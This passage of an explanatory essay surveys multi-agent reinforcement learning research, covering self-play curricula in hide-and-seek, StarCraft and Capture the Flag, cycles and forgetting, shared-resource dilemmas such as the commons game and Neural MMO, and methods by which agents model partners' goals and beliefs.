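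Hide-and-seek agents had the advantage of not needing anyone to choose the interesting features of the world for them. But the comparison relied on how far agents and boxes moved and on the researchers' impression that building shelters is more relevant to humans than moving boxes around. It also left out a third option, a single agent given many varied tasks.

The researchers then tested whether the agents had learned anything useful for other tasks. They took networks trained on hide-and-seek, replaced the final layer and trained them further on five new tasks with the same kinds of objects and actions. For comparison, they did the same with networks trained for curiosity and with untrained networks. In the object-counting task, they trained only a new output layer that read the answer from the network's memory.

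| Test | What the agent has to do | Result of training on hide-and-seek first |
|---|---|---|
| Object counting | Say how many boxes have gone out of sight on each side | Slightly worse than curiosity |
| Lock and return | Find a box, lock it and go back to the starting point | Slightly better than both alternatives |
| Sequential lock | Discover the order in which four boxes can be locked | Slightly better than both |
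| Construction from blueprint | Put boxes on marked sites | Slightly better than both |
| Shelter construction | Build a shelter around a cylinder | Same final reward as an untrained network, but slightly slower learning |

The last result is the most surprising, since the agents had played hundreds of millions of games involving shelters. OpenAI commented that the agents could clearly move objects precisely, but could not use this skill in other contexts after only a little further training. Baker and colleagues suspect the network's skills are entangled, so further training cannot easily separate shelter building from the rest of the game. They attribute the gains on the other tests to features the network had learned to recognise, which are easier to reuse than skills.

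They also tested networks saved at each of the six stages. Performance on lock and return rose from stage to stage and ended 20% higher, which suggests the agents' memory improved. But networks from the first stage, before the agents had used any tools, did about as well as later ones on the two building tasks and much better at object counting. The curriculum kept producing new strategies, but the agents' general ability did not steadily improve, so premise 3 can hold while premise 5 fails. The tests cannot show how much of the benefit came from the opponents' learning, because no comparison group practised against opponents with frozen policies.

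### Cycles, forgetting and dead ends

In hide-and-seek, each new strategy countered the previous one without bringing back an older one. *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (2019) explains that self-play assumes transitivity, meaning that an agent that beats its latest version will also beat all the earlier ones. Rock-paper-scissors breaks this assumption. An agent can go from playing mostly rock to mostly paper, then mostly scissors, then rock again, so that each version beats the one before but the agent ends up where it began. In *A Comparison of Self-Play Algorithms*, almost all the saved versions of an agent trained by simple self-play cycled between winning and losing in this way.

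Forgetting can have the same effect in games where lasting progress is possible. Training keeps adjusting the same weights, so a network that no longer plays against an old strategy may lose the ability to beat it. The old strategy then works again, and the agents have to relearn how to beat it. Some forgetting is harmless, though. As Leibo and colleagues note, the Go program AlphaGo Zero rediscovered several standard move sequences used by human experts and later dropped some of them, presumably because it had found better ones.

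The curriculum can also end because the agents reach an equilibrium. Leibo and colleagues expect this in games with few strategies, whereas Go and chess have so many that new ideas can keep appearing for a very long time. An equilibrium can be a poor outcome, as mutual defection is in the one-round prisoner's dilemma. Designers can try to prevent such stagnation by changing the agents' incentives, for example by giving each agent a share of its kin's rewards.

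*Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (2020) proposes that cycles matter most at intermediate levels of skill. It describes a game as a stack of layers, one for each level of skill, with cycles occurring between policies in the same layer. The stack is shaped like a spinning top, narrow at both ends and wide in the middle. Beginners can improve in ways that help against almost everyone, and experts who have perfected the necessary skills have few cycles left between them. In the middle, many competent styles of play beat one another in circles. *Equilibrium-Invariant Embedding, Metric Space, and Fundamental Set of 2×2 Normal-Form Games* (2023) tested this idea on 888 policies for the video game StarCraft II. Late in training, players mostly had a clear preference for the strategies they already used, which fits the narrow top.

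### Populations and leagues

The usual remedy for cycles is to make the agent play against many opponents at once. If it faces a rock player, a paper player and a scissors player together, switching options no longer helps, because it gains against one opponent exactly what it loses against another. In a richer game, the agent can then gain only by finding a strategy that works against all of them, which moves it up a layer. Wider layers require more opponents. *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) reports that with simulated strategies, games with larger cycles required larger populations before training stabilized, although in chess the required number did not always match the size of the largest group of strategies that beat one another in cycles.

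Fictitious self-play applies this remedy by training the agent against all its past versions equally often. This wastes many games, since the agent may already beat most of those versions nearly every time, and *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) notes that such opponents provide only a weak learning signal. Prioritised fictitious self-play chooses past opponents according to the agent's chance *x* of beating them. One version weights each opponent by x(1 − x), the same expression as the variance above, which favours evenly matched opponents. Another uses 1 − x, or a power of it, which favours the opponents that are hardest to beat. With three past opponents, the agent would divide its games as follows.

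| Agent's chance of winning | Equal shares | Weight x(1 − x) | Weight 1 − x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 33% | 2% | 1% |
| 0.5 | 33% | 60% | 38% |
| 0.2 | 33% | 38% | 61% |

An early success with a population of agents came in Capture the Flag, a team game within the video game Quake III Arena. In *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (2018), Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues trained 30 agents together in two-against-two games on randomly generated maps. The program weighted its choice of opponents and teammates by a bell curve centred on a 50% chance of winning, so that the result would be uncertain enough to learn from. An opponent that an agent beat 99% of the time had about one seventy-fifth of the weight of an equal one. Weaker agents periodically copied stronger ones, with small random changes to their learning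 settings.

In one comparison, agents trained by self-play with a reward only for winning or losing learned nothing, because each result was the only feedback on thousands of actions. Agents that also earned points for events such as picking up a flag did learn. Two copies of such an agent were later tested on fetching flags together on unfamiliar maps with no opponents. They collected 9 flags per match if the agent had trained by self-play and 14 if it had trained in a population. Some of this gain may have come from better learning settings rather than more varied partners and opponents. The full version, with a more elaborate memory and a reward that evolved during training, collected 37, close to the 44 collected by agents trained specifically to fetch.

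The full agents won more often than strong human players on maps that neither had seen. Two professional games testers played against a fixed pair of the agents and, after twelve hours of practice, won only a quarter of the games on changing maps. But on a single unchanging map, the testers learned to win consistently within six hours by mapping the routes the agents used most and avoiding them. The agents were no longer training, so their policy could not adapt to the testers' strategy. Jaderberg and colleagues also found it difficult to keep the population diverse.

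StarCraft II, in which players gather resources and build armies, posed a harder test because it contains a huge number of strategies that beat one another in circles. According to DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), even fictitious self-play was not enough to produce strong players. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, therefore built a league with three kinds of agent:

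- Three main agents, one for each of the game's three races, tried to beat everyone. They played 35% of their games against current main agents and 50% against past players, mostly the hardest. The rest were against past exploiters and old versions of main agents that they had forgotten how to beat.
- Three main exploiters looked for weaknesses in the main agents. They did not need to be good at beating anyone else.
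- Six league exploiters looked for strategies that nobody in the league could beat.

DeepMind compares the exploiters to friends who help a player practise by exposing their flaws. The program regularly saved frozen copies of all agents as new opponents, and often reset the exploiters to find different weaknesses. After 44 days the league had created almost 900 players, and the main agents ranked above 99.8% of human players on the official server. The best mixture of players in the league consisted mainly of recent ones, which suggests that old strategies were not coming back. In a smaller comparison, simple self-play also produced players with high ratings, but they were more likely to forget how to beat a past version of themselves.

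People had already discovered many of the strategies that the league kept in play. Every agent began by imitating 971,000 recorded human games, which was enough to put it above 84% of players before league training began. That training penalized agents for straying too far from human play, and also rewarded the main agents for following opening strategies sampled from human games. Vinyals and colleagues considered this human data critical. Without it, a beginner that tried building aircraft would only lose more often, since it would need thousands of correct steps before aircraft became useful.

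### Keeping the curriculum going

Recent work has applied these remedies to programs written by language models. *Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) used Core War, a 1984 game in which programs share a computer's memory and try to crash one another. In each round, a language model wrote new programs and modified existing ones, and the program that did best against the previous champions became the next champion. The paper built on Foundation Model Self-Play, a 2025 method in which language models write the policies that compete. The language model's weights stay the same throughout, so any improvement is in the programs.

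Programs evolved against a single human-written opponent were narrow specialists that, on average, beat or tied only 27.9% of a collection of human-written programs. Over many rounds, the champions became better at handling human-written programs they had never faced in training. Training against all previous champions instead of only the latest one reduced the number of rock-paper-scissors cycles by 77%.

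But the champions also changed less and less from round toround. This is partly because a new champion is half of the opposition when there are two but only a tenth when there are ten. Keeping old champions as opponents prevents cycles, but it also reduces the influence of each new one. Champions from separate runs also came to behave more alike, although their code remained different. Kumar and colleagues had not expected this, and suggest that the game may favour one general-purpose style of play. The convergence was weak and appeared only when they combined many runs. If it is real, competition can produce more general programs while leaving fewer new challenges for them to learn from.

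Larger simulations can keep producing new problems for longer. In *Scaling Curriculum Learning For Autonomous Driving* (2026), many simulated cars learn by self-play in the same traffic. When some cars improve, they take different paths and get in the way of others, so a scene that the cars had nearly mastered becomes difficult again, especially in dense traffic. The policy changed so much with each update that the program's records of which scenes were difficult quickly went out of date, and the researchers had to sample scenes more widely. The cars were rewarded for reaching their goal and penalized for crashing or leaving the road, so even a steady supply of difficult scenes gave them no reason to learn smooth lane changes or obey speed limits.

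Language models can also train by setting problems for one another. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) describes systems such as R-Zero, in which one copy of a model learns to set problems near the limit of what another copy can solve, ideally problems that the second copy gets right about half the time. The survey's main finding is that this kind of training collapses by default unless something controls which examples enter the training data and ties the reward to reality. The rules of Go determine who has won, but two copies of a language model have no such external check and may reward each other for the same mistake. Long conversations between copies also tend to drift towards the same few patterns whatever the topic, instead of providing a growing curriculum. One remedy again uses a population, with separate groups of models checking one another's work.

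*A Compositional Framework for Open-ended Intelligence* (2026) argues that even an endless series of harder problems is open-ended in the sense that matters for intelligence only if the agent learns a compact set of skills that it can recombine for other kinds of task. Otherwise self-play may just accumulate brittle policies and tricks that work in one game. The hide-and-seek agents learned to build shelters, lock ramps and ride on boxes, but none of this gave them a head start when they had to build a shelter around a cylinder.

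## What scarcity changes

The hide-and-seek agents earned reward for hiding and seeking, so their reward did not come from anything that could run out. When agents depend on a limited resource instead, whatever one takes is no longer there for the others, and if they all take too much, the resource may never grow back.

### A shared stock

Suppose that ten agents fish in the same lake. If the lake holds *x* fish, the stock in the next round is

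next stock = x + rx(1 − x/K) − harvest

K (here 100) is the most fish the lake can support, and r (here 0.4) sets how quickly they breed. The stock grows slowly when the lake is nearly empty, because few fish are left to breed, and when it is nearly full, because there is little room for more. Growth is fastest at 50 fish, when the lake gains 0.4 × 50 × 0.5 = 10 fish a round. Ten agents that each take 1 fish a round can therefore hold the stock at 50 indefinitely, but they have no margin for error.

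If the agents take 2 fish each per round, the stock falls from 50 to 40, then to about 30, 18 and 4, and runs out in the fifth round. By then, each agent has caught about 8.5 fish. Agents that took 1 fish each per round would pass that total in the ninth round and could keep fishing.

A single greedy agent can also empty the lake. If it takes 2 fish a round while the other nine take 1, the stock runs out in the 22nd round. The greedy agent ends up with about 42 fish and the others with about 21 each. At 1 fish a round, it would have needed 42 rounds to catch as many, so an agent that looks fewer than 42 rounds ahead does better by being greedy.

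Economists call a stock like this a common-pool resource, because anyone can harvest it and every harvest leaves less for the rest. In a lake ten times the size, growth at the halfway point would be 100 fish a round, and the same ten agents could take 2 each without affecting one another's catch. Premise 1, that scarcity makes each agent's reward depend on what the others do, therefore follows almost directly from the numbers in this example. Premise 2 is less certain. An agent keeps every extra fish it catches, while all ten share the loss of future fish, so in the short run it gains by taking more, whatever the others do.

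### Gathering and Wolfpack

In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent cooperates or defects by making a single choice, but an agent harvesting from a lake or an orchard first has to learn how to collect food, work with a partner or drive a rival away. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) defined a kind of game that includes this learning, called a sequential social dilemma, in which cooperation and defection are policies that play out over many steps.

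To test whether a game is a sequential social dilemma, researchers sort trained policies into cooperative and defecting ones by some measure, such as how often they attack. They then play the policies against one another, and the average rewards correspond to the four payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma, R, P, S and T. The game qualifies if R exceeds both P and S, 2R exceeds T + S, and the agents have at least one of two reasons to defect. These are greed, when exploiting a cooperator earns more reward than cooperating with it (T > R), and fear, when defecting against a defector earns more than cooperating with it (P > S).

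In the game Gathering, two agents collect apples, which give a reward of 1 each and reappear after a delay. An agent can also fire a beam at its rival, and two hits remove the rival for a while. Hitting the rival earns no direct reward. After 40 million steps of training, agents fired more often if apples were scarce or if a hit rival stayed away for longer. When apples were very abundant, even agents that weighted future reward heavily did not learn to fight, because the apples came back faster than one agent could collect them and removing the rival brought no benefit.

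According to DeepMind, agents with larger networks were more aggressive at every level of scarcity. Leibo and colleagues explain that an agent can pick apples while almost ignoring its rival, but needs a more complex policy to hit a moving target. Scarcity therefore gave the agents something harder to learn.

Their second game, Wolfpack, reversed the effect of network size. Two agents hunt a prey, and a capture brings more reward if both are nearby. Hunting together is harder to learn than hunting alone, and agents with larger networks did it more often. Some pairs met before hunting, while in others one agent found the prey and waited for its partner. In both games, larger networks led agents to learn the behaviour that was difficult and brought high reward, whether hostile or friendly. But these networks were very small, and each agent learned as if the other were part of its surroundings,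 without reasoning about what the other might be learning.

### The commons game

Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, built a game in which agents could destroy the food supply. Twelve agents pick apples, and an apple's chance of growing back in each step depends on how many others remain within two squares. The chance is 10% with more than four apples nearby, 5% with three or four, 1% with one or two, and zero with none. A patch picked bare therefore stays bare until the game resets, which happens every 1,000 steps. Here too, agents can fire a beam that removes its target for 25 steps.

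A lone agent learned to harvest sustainably, since nobody else could take the apples it left behind. With twelve agents, an individual's reward was a poor measure of how the group was doing, so Perolat and colleagues used four other measures.

| Measure | How they calculated it |
|---|---|
| Efficiency | The total reward of all agents, divided by the length of the game |
| Equality | 1 minus the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality |
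| Sustainability | The average time at which agents collect their apples, which is early if they strip the map |
| Peace | The average number of agents that are in play rather than serving a time-out |

Training went through three phases, which Perolat and colleagues call naivety, tragedy and maturity. In the naivety phase, the agents wandered about, learned to head for dense patches and stopped using the beam because it brought them no benefit. The stock stayed healthy for about 900 games. In the tragedy phase, the agents had become so good at picking apples that they stripped the map about halfway through each game, and at the worst point they collected less than half as many apples as when they had moved at random. The maturity phase began after about 1,500 games, and efficiency and sustainability recovered to slightly above their original levels.

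The agents recovered by learning to shoot one another, first when apples were very scarce and later when they were more plentiful. Agents that were shot had to sit out for a time and could not eat, so the fighting left fewer agents eating apples. When the researchers disabled shooting, the agents harvested much less sustainably.

In another experiment, only one of the twelve agents could fire. It took over a territory, kept the other agents out and harvested it sustainably while they stripped the rest of the map. When all the agents could fire, walls with a single entrance made territories easier to defend, and rewards became less equal.

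Perolat and colleagues also compared policies that used the beam with policies that did not. Late in training, an agent earned more by using the beam, however many others used it. The only equilibrium was for everyone to fire, although the group would have earned the most with seven peaceful members. An agent could therefore choose correctly whether to fire without predicting what others would do, as in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, though it still had to locate its rivals and aim. Perolat and colleagues suggest that trial and error may sometimes be enough to manage a shared resource without advanced cognition.

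### Crowding and exploration in Neural MMO

Agents that are short of food could also look for it elsewhere. *Neural MMO* (Suarez, Du and colleagues, 2019) tested whether crowding encourages this in a grid world modelled on massively multiplayer online games. Agents receive a reward of 1 for each step they survive, and they need both food and water. Water never runs out, but eating from a food tile empties it, and the tile then has only a 2.5% chance of refilling in each step. A single agent can survive easily.

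Suarez and colleagues trained populations of up to 16, 32, 64 and 128 agents. When they put populations of different sizes into the same world, agents from the larger population always survived longer. Larger populations also explored more on a fixed map, but populations of every size explored well on randomly generated maps, so crowding was not the only way to get agents to explore. The larger populations also contained more separately trained networks, so we can't separate the effect of crowding from that of more varied rivals in these contests. The researchers describe competition as "a curriculum magnifier, not a curriculum in and of itself". That fits hide-and-seek, where the agents learned fewer strategies without walls.

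*The Neural MMO Platform for Massively Multiagent Research* (Suarez, Du et al., 2021) compared populations of up to 4, 32 and 256 agents. The smallest population foraged only near where its members started, while the larger ones learned to cover the whole map. When the researchers put agents from a small population into a crowded world, many starved. The experiment changed the number of agents rather than the amount of food, so some of the difference may come from the extra experience a larger population supplies in each game.

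In a longer run with fighting allowed, the agents' only reward signal was a penalty for dying. They first learned to forage and explore, then to fight one another, and finally to attack computer-controlled characters that did not fight back and dropped armour.

The skills were not very impressive, though. On small maps, hand-written foragers that ignored other agents survived an average of 252 steps among copies of themselves, while trained foragers survived 132 among copies of themselves. On large maps, the figures were 3,224 and 356. Cooperation was even weaker. Agents in teams of four learned nothing significant until the researchers prevented teammates from attacking one another and rewarded agents for attacking opponents. The teams then split into pairs to fight other pairs.

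Later versions of Neural MMO added professions such as alchemy and a market where agents trade items. *The NeurIPS 2022 Neural MMO Challenge* (2023) describes a contest that attracted 500 participants, in which 16 populations competed at a time. In *Neural MMO 2.0* (2023), Suárez, Isola and colleagues report that even the best entries in their latest contest had not learned to use all the game's systems, and that teammates specialised little. They blamed the broad goal of survival, which let a few strategies dominate, and gave agents explicit tasks instead. *Massively Multiagent Minigames for Training Generalist Agents* (2024) describes a further version in which one network learns several smaller games.

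The next contest tested entries on new tasks, maps and opponents. *Results of the NeurIPS 2023 Neural MMO Competition on Multi-task Reinforcement Learning* (Choe, Suárez and colleagues, 2025) reports that the best entry completed about 25% of the tasks, against 6% for the organisers' example agent. Among 128 copies of itself, it completed only 17%, because strong rivals got in the way. Both joint winners had removed their agents' ability to give away items or gold. One explained that giving did not help because teamwork did not count in the contest.

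### Programs with a single energy budget

An agent in the commons game loses only a little time by fighting. *Tapes Together Strong* (Jha, Cicala and colleagues, 2026) imposes a more serious constraint, because its agents must use the same supply of energy to compute, copy themselves and steal.

The simulation starts with 16,384 programs of 32 random bytes each, written in machine code for a modified Z80, a simple processor from the 1970s. In each round, it gives every program 24 units of energy and pairs it with another program in a shared loop of 64 bytes. Each instruction uses 1 unit. If the two programs have energies E₁ and E₂, the first runs the next instruction with probability E₁ / (E₁ + E₂), so the program with more energy runs faster. At the end of the round, the simulation cuts the loop in half and returns both halves to the population. Energy carries over from one round to the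 next.

The programs have no command for copying themselves, so a program reproduces only if its instructions write its own bytes over its partner's. Programs that do this arose from the random bytes. Mutations occasionally change a byte.

A program can also steal energy from its partner, but it receives only 80% of what the partner loses. Suppose copying takes 11 instructions, as in an efficient copier written by hand, and a thief takes 10 units. Each program's energy then changes as follows.

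| | The partner does not steal | The partner steals |
|---|---|---|
| **The program does not steal** | 24 − 11 = 13 | 24 − 11 − 10 = 3 |
| **The program steals** | 24 − 11 + 8 = 21 | 24 − 11 − 10 + 8 = 11 |

Stealing gains a program 8 units whatever its partner does, but two thieves finish with 11 each instead of the 13 they would have had if neither stole. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and the programs have none of the usual reasons to cooperate, because in the mixed population they meet partners at random and cannot remember earlier encounters. Based on these payoffs alone, thieves should take over the population.

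Yet stealing remained rare, even in mixed populations. Jha and colleagues' first explanation is that the table counts energy, while a program spreads by completing copies. Each theft destroys some of the pair's energy, which slows both programs. Under their simplified formula, a program that steals 17 or more units with each of its 11 writes will use up the pair's 48 units before it finishes copying itself. In a test without mutation, thieves became much less successful when each theft increased from 16 units to 32.

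But starvation cannot be the whole explanation. In another test, where the stealing instruction could evolve more easily, thieves made up 31% of the population when each theft took 16 units of energy, 8% at 24 units and 30% at 64. Changing the thief's share of the stolen energy from 25% to 95% made little difference.

Jha and colleagues therefore examined the order of events in a simpler model, where every agent always cooperates or always defects. When reproduction depended on an agent's energy after an encounter, defectors took over because they could use their gains immediately. When it depended on energy before the encounter, cooperators took over. When agents could inherit different timings, cooperators won whenever mutual defection reduced energy or left it unchanged, and kept a substantial share of the population even when it increased energy. Jha and colleagues conclude that wasteful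 theft sustains cooperation only if the way agents reproduce can also evolve.

Programs on a grid, which met only their four neighbours, also rarely stole. They evolved more complex ways of copying themselves than programs in the mixed population, and became more alike. The grid mattered most when some places received more energy than others. Under those conditions, mixed populations stayed simple and had little energy, while on the grid efficient copiers evolved in the energy-rich areas and spread to the poorer ones.

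The mixed populations weaken the claim that scarcity must select for social cognition. The programs faced a social dilemma over a scarce resource and mostly avoided stealing, even though they had no memory, reputation or model of their partners. This cooperation was very limited, since a program that did not steal could still erase its partner by copying itself over it. The result also depended on the rules. In one version, stealing spread through much of the population when the program with more energy always ran first and each theft took 16 units.

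### When more capable agents do worse together

Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, found that whether more capable agents do better together than simpler ones depends on how scarce the resource is. Seven small language models shared a resource that only a certain number could use at once, like cars at a few charging points. In each round, every agent either tried to use the resource or held back. If there was room for everyone who tried, they each scored 1 and the others each lost 1. If too many tried, the resource overloaded and the scores were reversed.

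Each agent used a model to predict the next number of attempts from recent ones, and the prediction determined how likely the agent was to try. In the more sophisticated populations, agents used different models and learned how far to follow or go against the prediction. In the most sophisticated population, they also formed groups with agents that had similar habits.

These additions helped when there was room for more than about half of the population, and overloads became very rare. With less room, the simplest population usually did best. When the resource had room for only one of the seven agents, the most sophisticated population overloaded it in 91.5% of rounds. The simplest agents each tried to use it at random with a probability of one in seven, which works out to an overload in about 26% of rounds. The sophisticated agents usually formed two groups of three, with one agent left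 over, and members of a group tended to act together, so three agents often tried to use a resource with room for one.

Even so, agents that followed their model's prediction won about 84% of rounds in that population. They expected high demand and held back, and scored a point each time the others overloaded the resource. Their rewards therefore gave them little reason to change, although the group was failing almost constantly.

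"Intelligence" has a limited meaning in this experiment. The models had between 124 million and 410 million parameters, tiny by current standards. Their weights stayed fixed, and learning changed only one number per agent. Johnson also built the correct ratio of capacity to population into the simplest agents but did not give it to the others. Johnson cites a test by Mori and colleagues in which GPT-4-turbo, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did worse than smaller models in the same game, but much stronger models have appeared since.

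### When scarcity teaches

Programs most clearly learned something useful from scarcity in another experiment by Jha and colleagues, in which they could earn energy by doing sums. For the easy sum, a program added a constant to its own input, while for the joint sum it added its input to its partner's, which took more steps. Programs received free energy only when their reserves fell below a threshold. The lower this threshold, the more sums they solved.

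The rewards again formed a social dilemma. Two programs that solved the joint sum earned 6 units of reward each, and two that solved the easy one earned 5 each. If they chose differently, the program with the easy sum earned 7 and its partner 2. Most programs nevertheless came to solve the joint sum. But when they could no longer read their partner's input and had to find their own way to communicate it, joint solutions became much rarer and easy ones more common. Scarcity led the programs to develop arithmetic they could reach through small changes to their code, but not a reliable signal.

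When food is scarce, agents are more likely to learn to fight if they cannot produce more of it. In Gathering, an agent that already picked apples efficiently could increase its share only by removing its rival. In Wolfpack, agents earned a larger reward for working together, so they had a reason to learn to cooperate. A designer who wants agents to learn more than aggression from scarcity therefore has to include an option that is more rewarding than attacking and that agents can discover by trial and error.

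Extreme scarcity may also prevent agents from discovering anything. None of these experiments measured how exploration changed as food ran short, but Neural MMO shows how the problem could arise. Under its original rules, an agent moves only one tile per step and dies after about 37 steps if it finds neither food nor water. Agents that die early also provide no data on the later game. Choe and colleagues report that early deaths often left 90% of the data slots in the last quarter of a game empty, which destabilised learning until the organisers changed the software to exclude those slots.

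The two joint winners of that contest handled exploration differently. One protected new agents from attack for up to 20 steps. It had found that long protection helped agents explore at first but did not prepare them for games with a different setting. The other gave agents a bonus for making more things happen, such as buying, selling and using items. Agents trained with this bonus did better on many kinds of task, partly because they learned to use gold, which they had not learned from struggling to survive.

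## How modelling other agents supplies learning signal

An agent that loses a fight over a bush learns only that something it did, perhaps hundreds of steps earlier, was a mistake. A game that ends in a win or a loss gives the agent at most 1 bit, which was too little for the Capture the Flag agents rewarded only for winning.

The same game offers far more information about the other players. If a partner chooses at every step among four moves that the agent considers equally likely, each choice gives the agent log₂ 4 = 2 bits, or 200 bits over 100 steps. Nobody has to label this data, because the partner's next move shows whether the agent's prediction was right.

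The figure of 200 bits is a ceiling. If the partner moves at random, there is no pattern to learn. Suppose that in any situation the partner makes one favourite move 85% of the time and each of the other three 5% of the time. The loss for each move is −log₂ of the probability the network gave it, so an untrained network that rates all four moves equally likely has a loss of 200 bits per game. A network that has learned the partner's habits perfectly still has a loss of about 85 bits. Learning those habits can therefore reduce the loss by at most 115 bits per game, and the possible reduction shrinks as the network improves. If the partner is also learning, its habits change, which gives the network something new to learn.

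### When a prediction is worth having

Information about others helps an agent only if it changes the agent's best action. Suppose an agent and a rival each walk to one of two bushes, and share the fruit equally if they choose the same one. The value of predicting the rival's choice *b* perfectly is

E[maxₐ r(a, b)] − maxₐ E[r(a, b)]

The value of predicting a rival's action *b* is the average reward of an agent that knows *b* before it chooses its own action *a*, minus the average reward of the best single action for an agent that doesn't. For example, two agents each choose one of two bushes, and split its fruit if they choose the same one. If each bush has 2 fruits and the rival is equally likely to choose either, an agent that can predict the rival gets 2 fruits every time and one that can't gets 1.5 on average, so the prediction is worth half a fruit. If one bush has 6 fruits and the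 other has 2, the agent should go to the larger bush whatever the rival does, because half of 6 is more than 2. Predicting the rival still supplies 1 bit of information, but it doesn't increase the agent's reward.

In *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in trained agents. They trained an agent with memory to play Overcooked-AI, a game in which two agents cook and serve soup together. Its partners had fixed policies and differed in how quickly they could prepare ingredients and serve. The agent could tell its partner which of these two jobs to do, and it earned reward only for soup.

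After training the agent, the researchers used a linear classifier to predict the partner's speed at each job from the agent's memory. The classifier did no better than chance at the start of a game, but became more accurate as the agent saw more of its partner. It was much less accurate for agents that had trained with equally varied partners but could not assign the jobs. Those agents could also observe their partners' abilities, but had less use for the information.

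Agents trained with varied partners also made more soup with unfamiliar partners than agents that had trained with a single partner or had no memory. An agent can therefore learn to keep track of its partner from reward alone, if its partners vary and it can act on what it learns about them.

### Predicting actions as an extra task

A designer can also train an agent directly to predict other agents' actions by adding a second output to its network. The network takes in what the agent sees and what every agent did in the last step, and the second output gives a probability for each action the others might take next. The loss is −log of the probability given to the action that follows. The policy and the predictor share their early layers, so the policy can use features the network learns for prediction.

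*Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues, 2018) tested this in two social dilemmas. In Harvest, agents share a stock of apples, much as in the commons game. In Cleanup, apples grow only if somebody cleans a polluted river. Groups of agents with the extra prediction task collected more apples than groups without it.

It does not always help. Raileanu, Denton and colleagues (2018), in *Modeling Others using Oneself in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, used a game in which two agents collect coins of three colours. Each agent has a goal colour that its partner cannot see, and both receive the reward

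R = (coins of one agent's colour)² + (coins of the other's colour)² − (coins of the third colour)²

If the pair has collected three coins of each goal colour and none of the third, the reward is 18. One more coin of the partner's colour raises it to 25, while one of the third colour instead lowers it to 17. An agent therefore needs to work out its partner's colour, and the only evidence is which coins the partner goes for.

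Agents with an added prediction task learned to predict their partner's next move about 50% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing among the five possible moves. Yet they picked up as many coins of the third colour as of their partner's colour. Many moves are easy to predict without knowing the partner's goal, so a network can become fairly accurate without learning that goal, which is the one fact that affects its own choices.

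### Inferring goals and hidden observations

In Self Other-Modeling, Raileanu and colleagues' alternative, the agent works out which goal would have led it to act as its partner did. The agent's network takes the state of the game, the agent's own goal and an estimate of the partner's goal, and produces a probability for each action. To update the estimate, the agent runs the same network from the partner's position and compares the output with the partner's actual move. The loss is again −log of the probability given to that move, and the agent reduces it by adjusting the estimated goal ten times after each move. The network's weights change only at the end of a game, according to the reward.

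In the coin game, agents using this method correctly identified their partner's colour and kept that answer until the end in about 75% of games. They collected more coins of that colour than of the third colour, and earned more reward than every comparison agent except one that was told the partner's colour.

Raileanu and colleagues also tried a competitive game with scarce resources. Each of two agents had to collect the ingredients of a secret recipe, but there were only enough for one to finish. Agents that inferred the rival's recipe won about 75 to 80% of games against agents that did not. In a third game, one agent had to stand on a switch to hold a door open for the other. The advantage was small here, partly because an agent must learn both roles before it can use its own policy to understand a partner in either role. The method assumes that other agents are much like the agent itself,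 which is less reasonable for unfamiliar agents than for copies.

Another approach drops this assumption and learns a compact description of the partner, called an embedding. Papoudakis, Christianos and Albrecht (2020), in *Agent Modelling under Partial Observability for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, call their version LIAM. An encoder reads the agent's own observations and actions so far and turns them into a short list of numbers, *z*. A decoder then tries to reconstruct from *z* what the partner is seeing, *o*, and doing, *a*. Over a game of *H* steps the loss is

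L = (1/H) Σ [(f(zₜ) − oₜ)² − log p(aₜ | zₜ)]

where *f* is the decoder's reconstruction of the observation and *p* is the probability that it gives to the partner's action. The policy receives *z* alongside the agent's own observation. After training, the designer discards the decoder, so the agent no longer needs access to anything the partner sees.

In one test, two agents had to walk to a landmark of their own colour, but each could see only the other's colour. They could exchange messages. In one game, the trained agent sent different messages and watched how its partner reacted. It first settled on the wrong colour and headed for the wrong landmark, then corrected itself after about ten steps. By that point in a game, the encoder usually held enough information to recover the agent's colour and the partner's actions with over 90% accuracy.

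Across three games, LIAM earned rewards closer to those of an agent that always saw its partner's observations and actions than to those of an agent with a memory but no separate model of the partner. When the researchers trained the decoder to reconstruct the agent's own next observation instead of the partner's, rewards were the lowest of any version they tried. The extra signal therefore came from data about the partner, which a designer can supply in a simulation but a forager would not normally have. The partners followed the same ten fixed policies in training and testing.

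### Machine Theory of Mind

None of these methods needs to represent that another agent can be mistaken. *Machine Theory of Mind* (Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues, 2018) tested whether a network called ToMnet could learn this from watching behaviour. ToMnet observes simple agents moving around a grid and collecting objects, and predicts what each will do next, without acting itself.

The network has three parts. The first summarizes an agent's character, such as which object it prefers, from its past games. The second summarizes the agent's current state of mind from the game in progress. The third combines these summaries with the grid's current layout to predict the agent's next action, the object it will take, and where it will spend its time. Training adjusts all three parts together to improve these predictions across many agents, so that the network needs only a few observations to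 predict a new agent's behavior. For agents that moved at random according to fixed preferences, its predictions were close to the best that probability theory allows.

Psychologists test children's understanding of false beliefs with a story about two girls. Sally puts an object somewhere and leaves, Anne moves it, and the child has to say where Sally will look. Rabinowitz and colleagues built a version of this test on the grid. An agent saw its favourite object but had to visit another square before returning to collect it. When it reached that square, the objects sometimes swapped places. The agent could see only a 5 × 5 area around itself, so it noticed a nearby swap and changed course, but after a distant swap it headed back to where the object had been.

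ToMnet's input covered the whole grid, including swaps the agent did not see. It correctly predicted that agents would react to nearby swaps and carry on as before after distant ones, though it slightly overestimated the effect of distant swaps. When agents differed in how far they could see, it also inferred each agent's range from past behaviour and adjusted its predictions.

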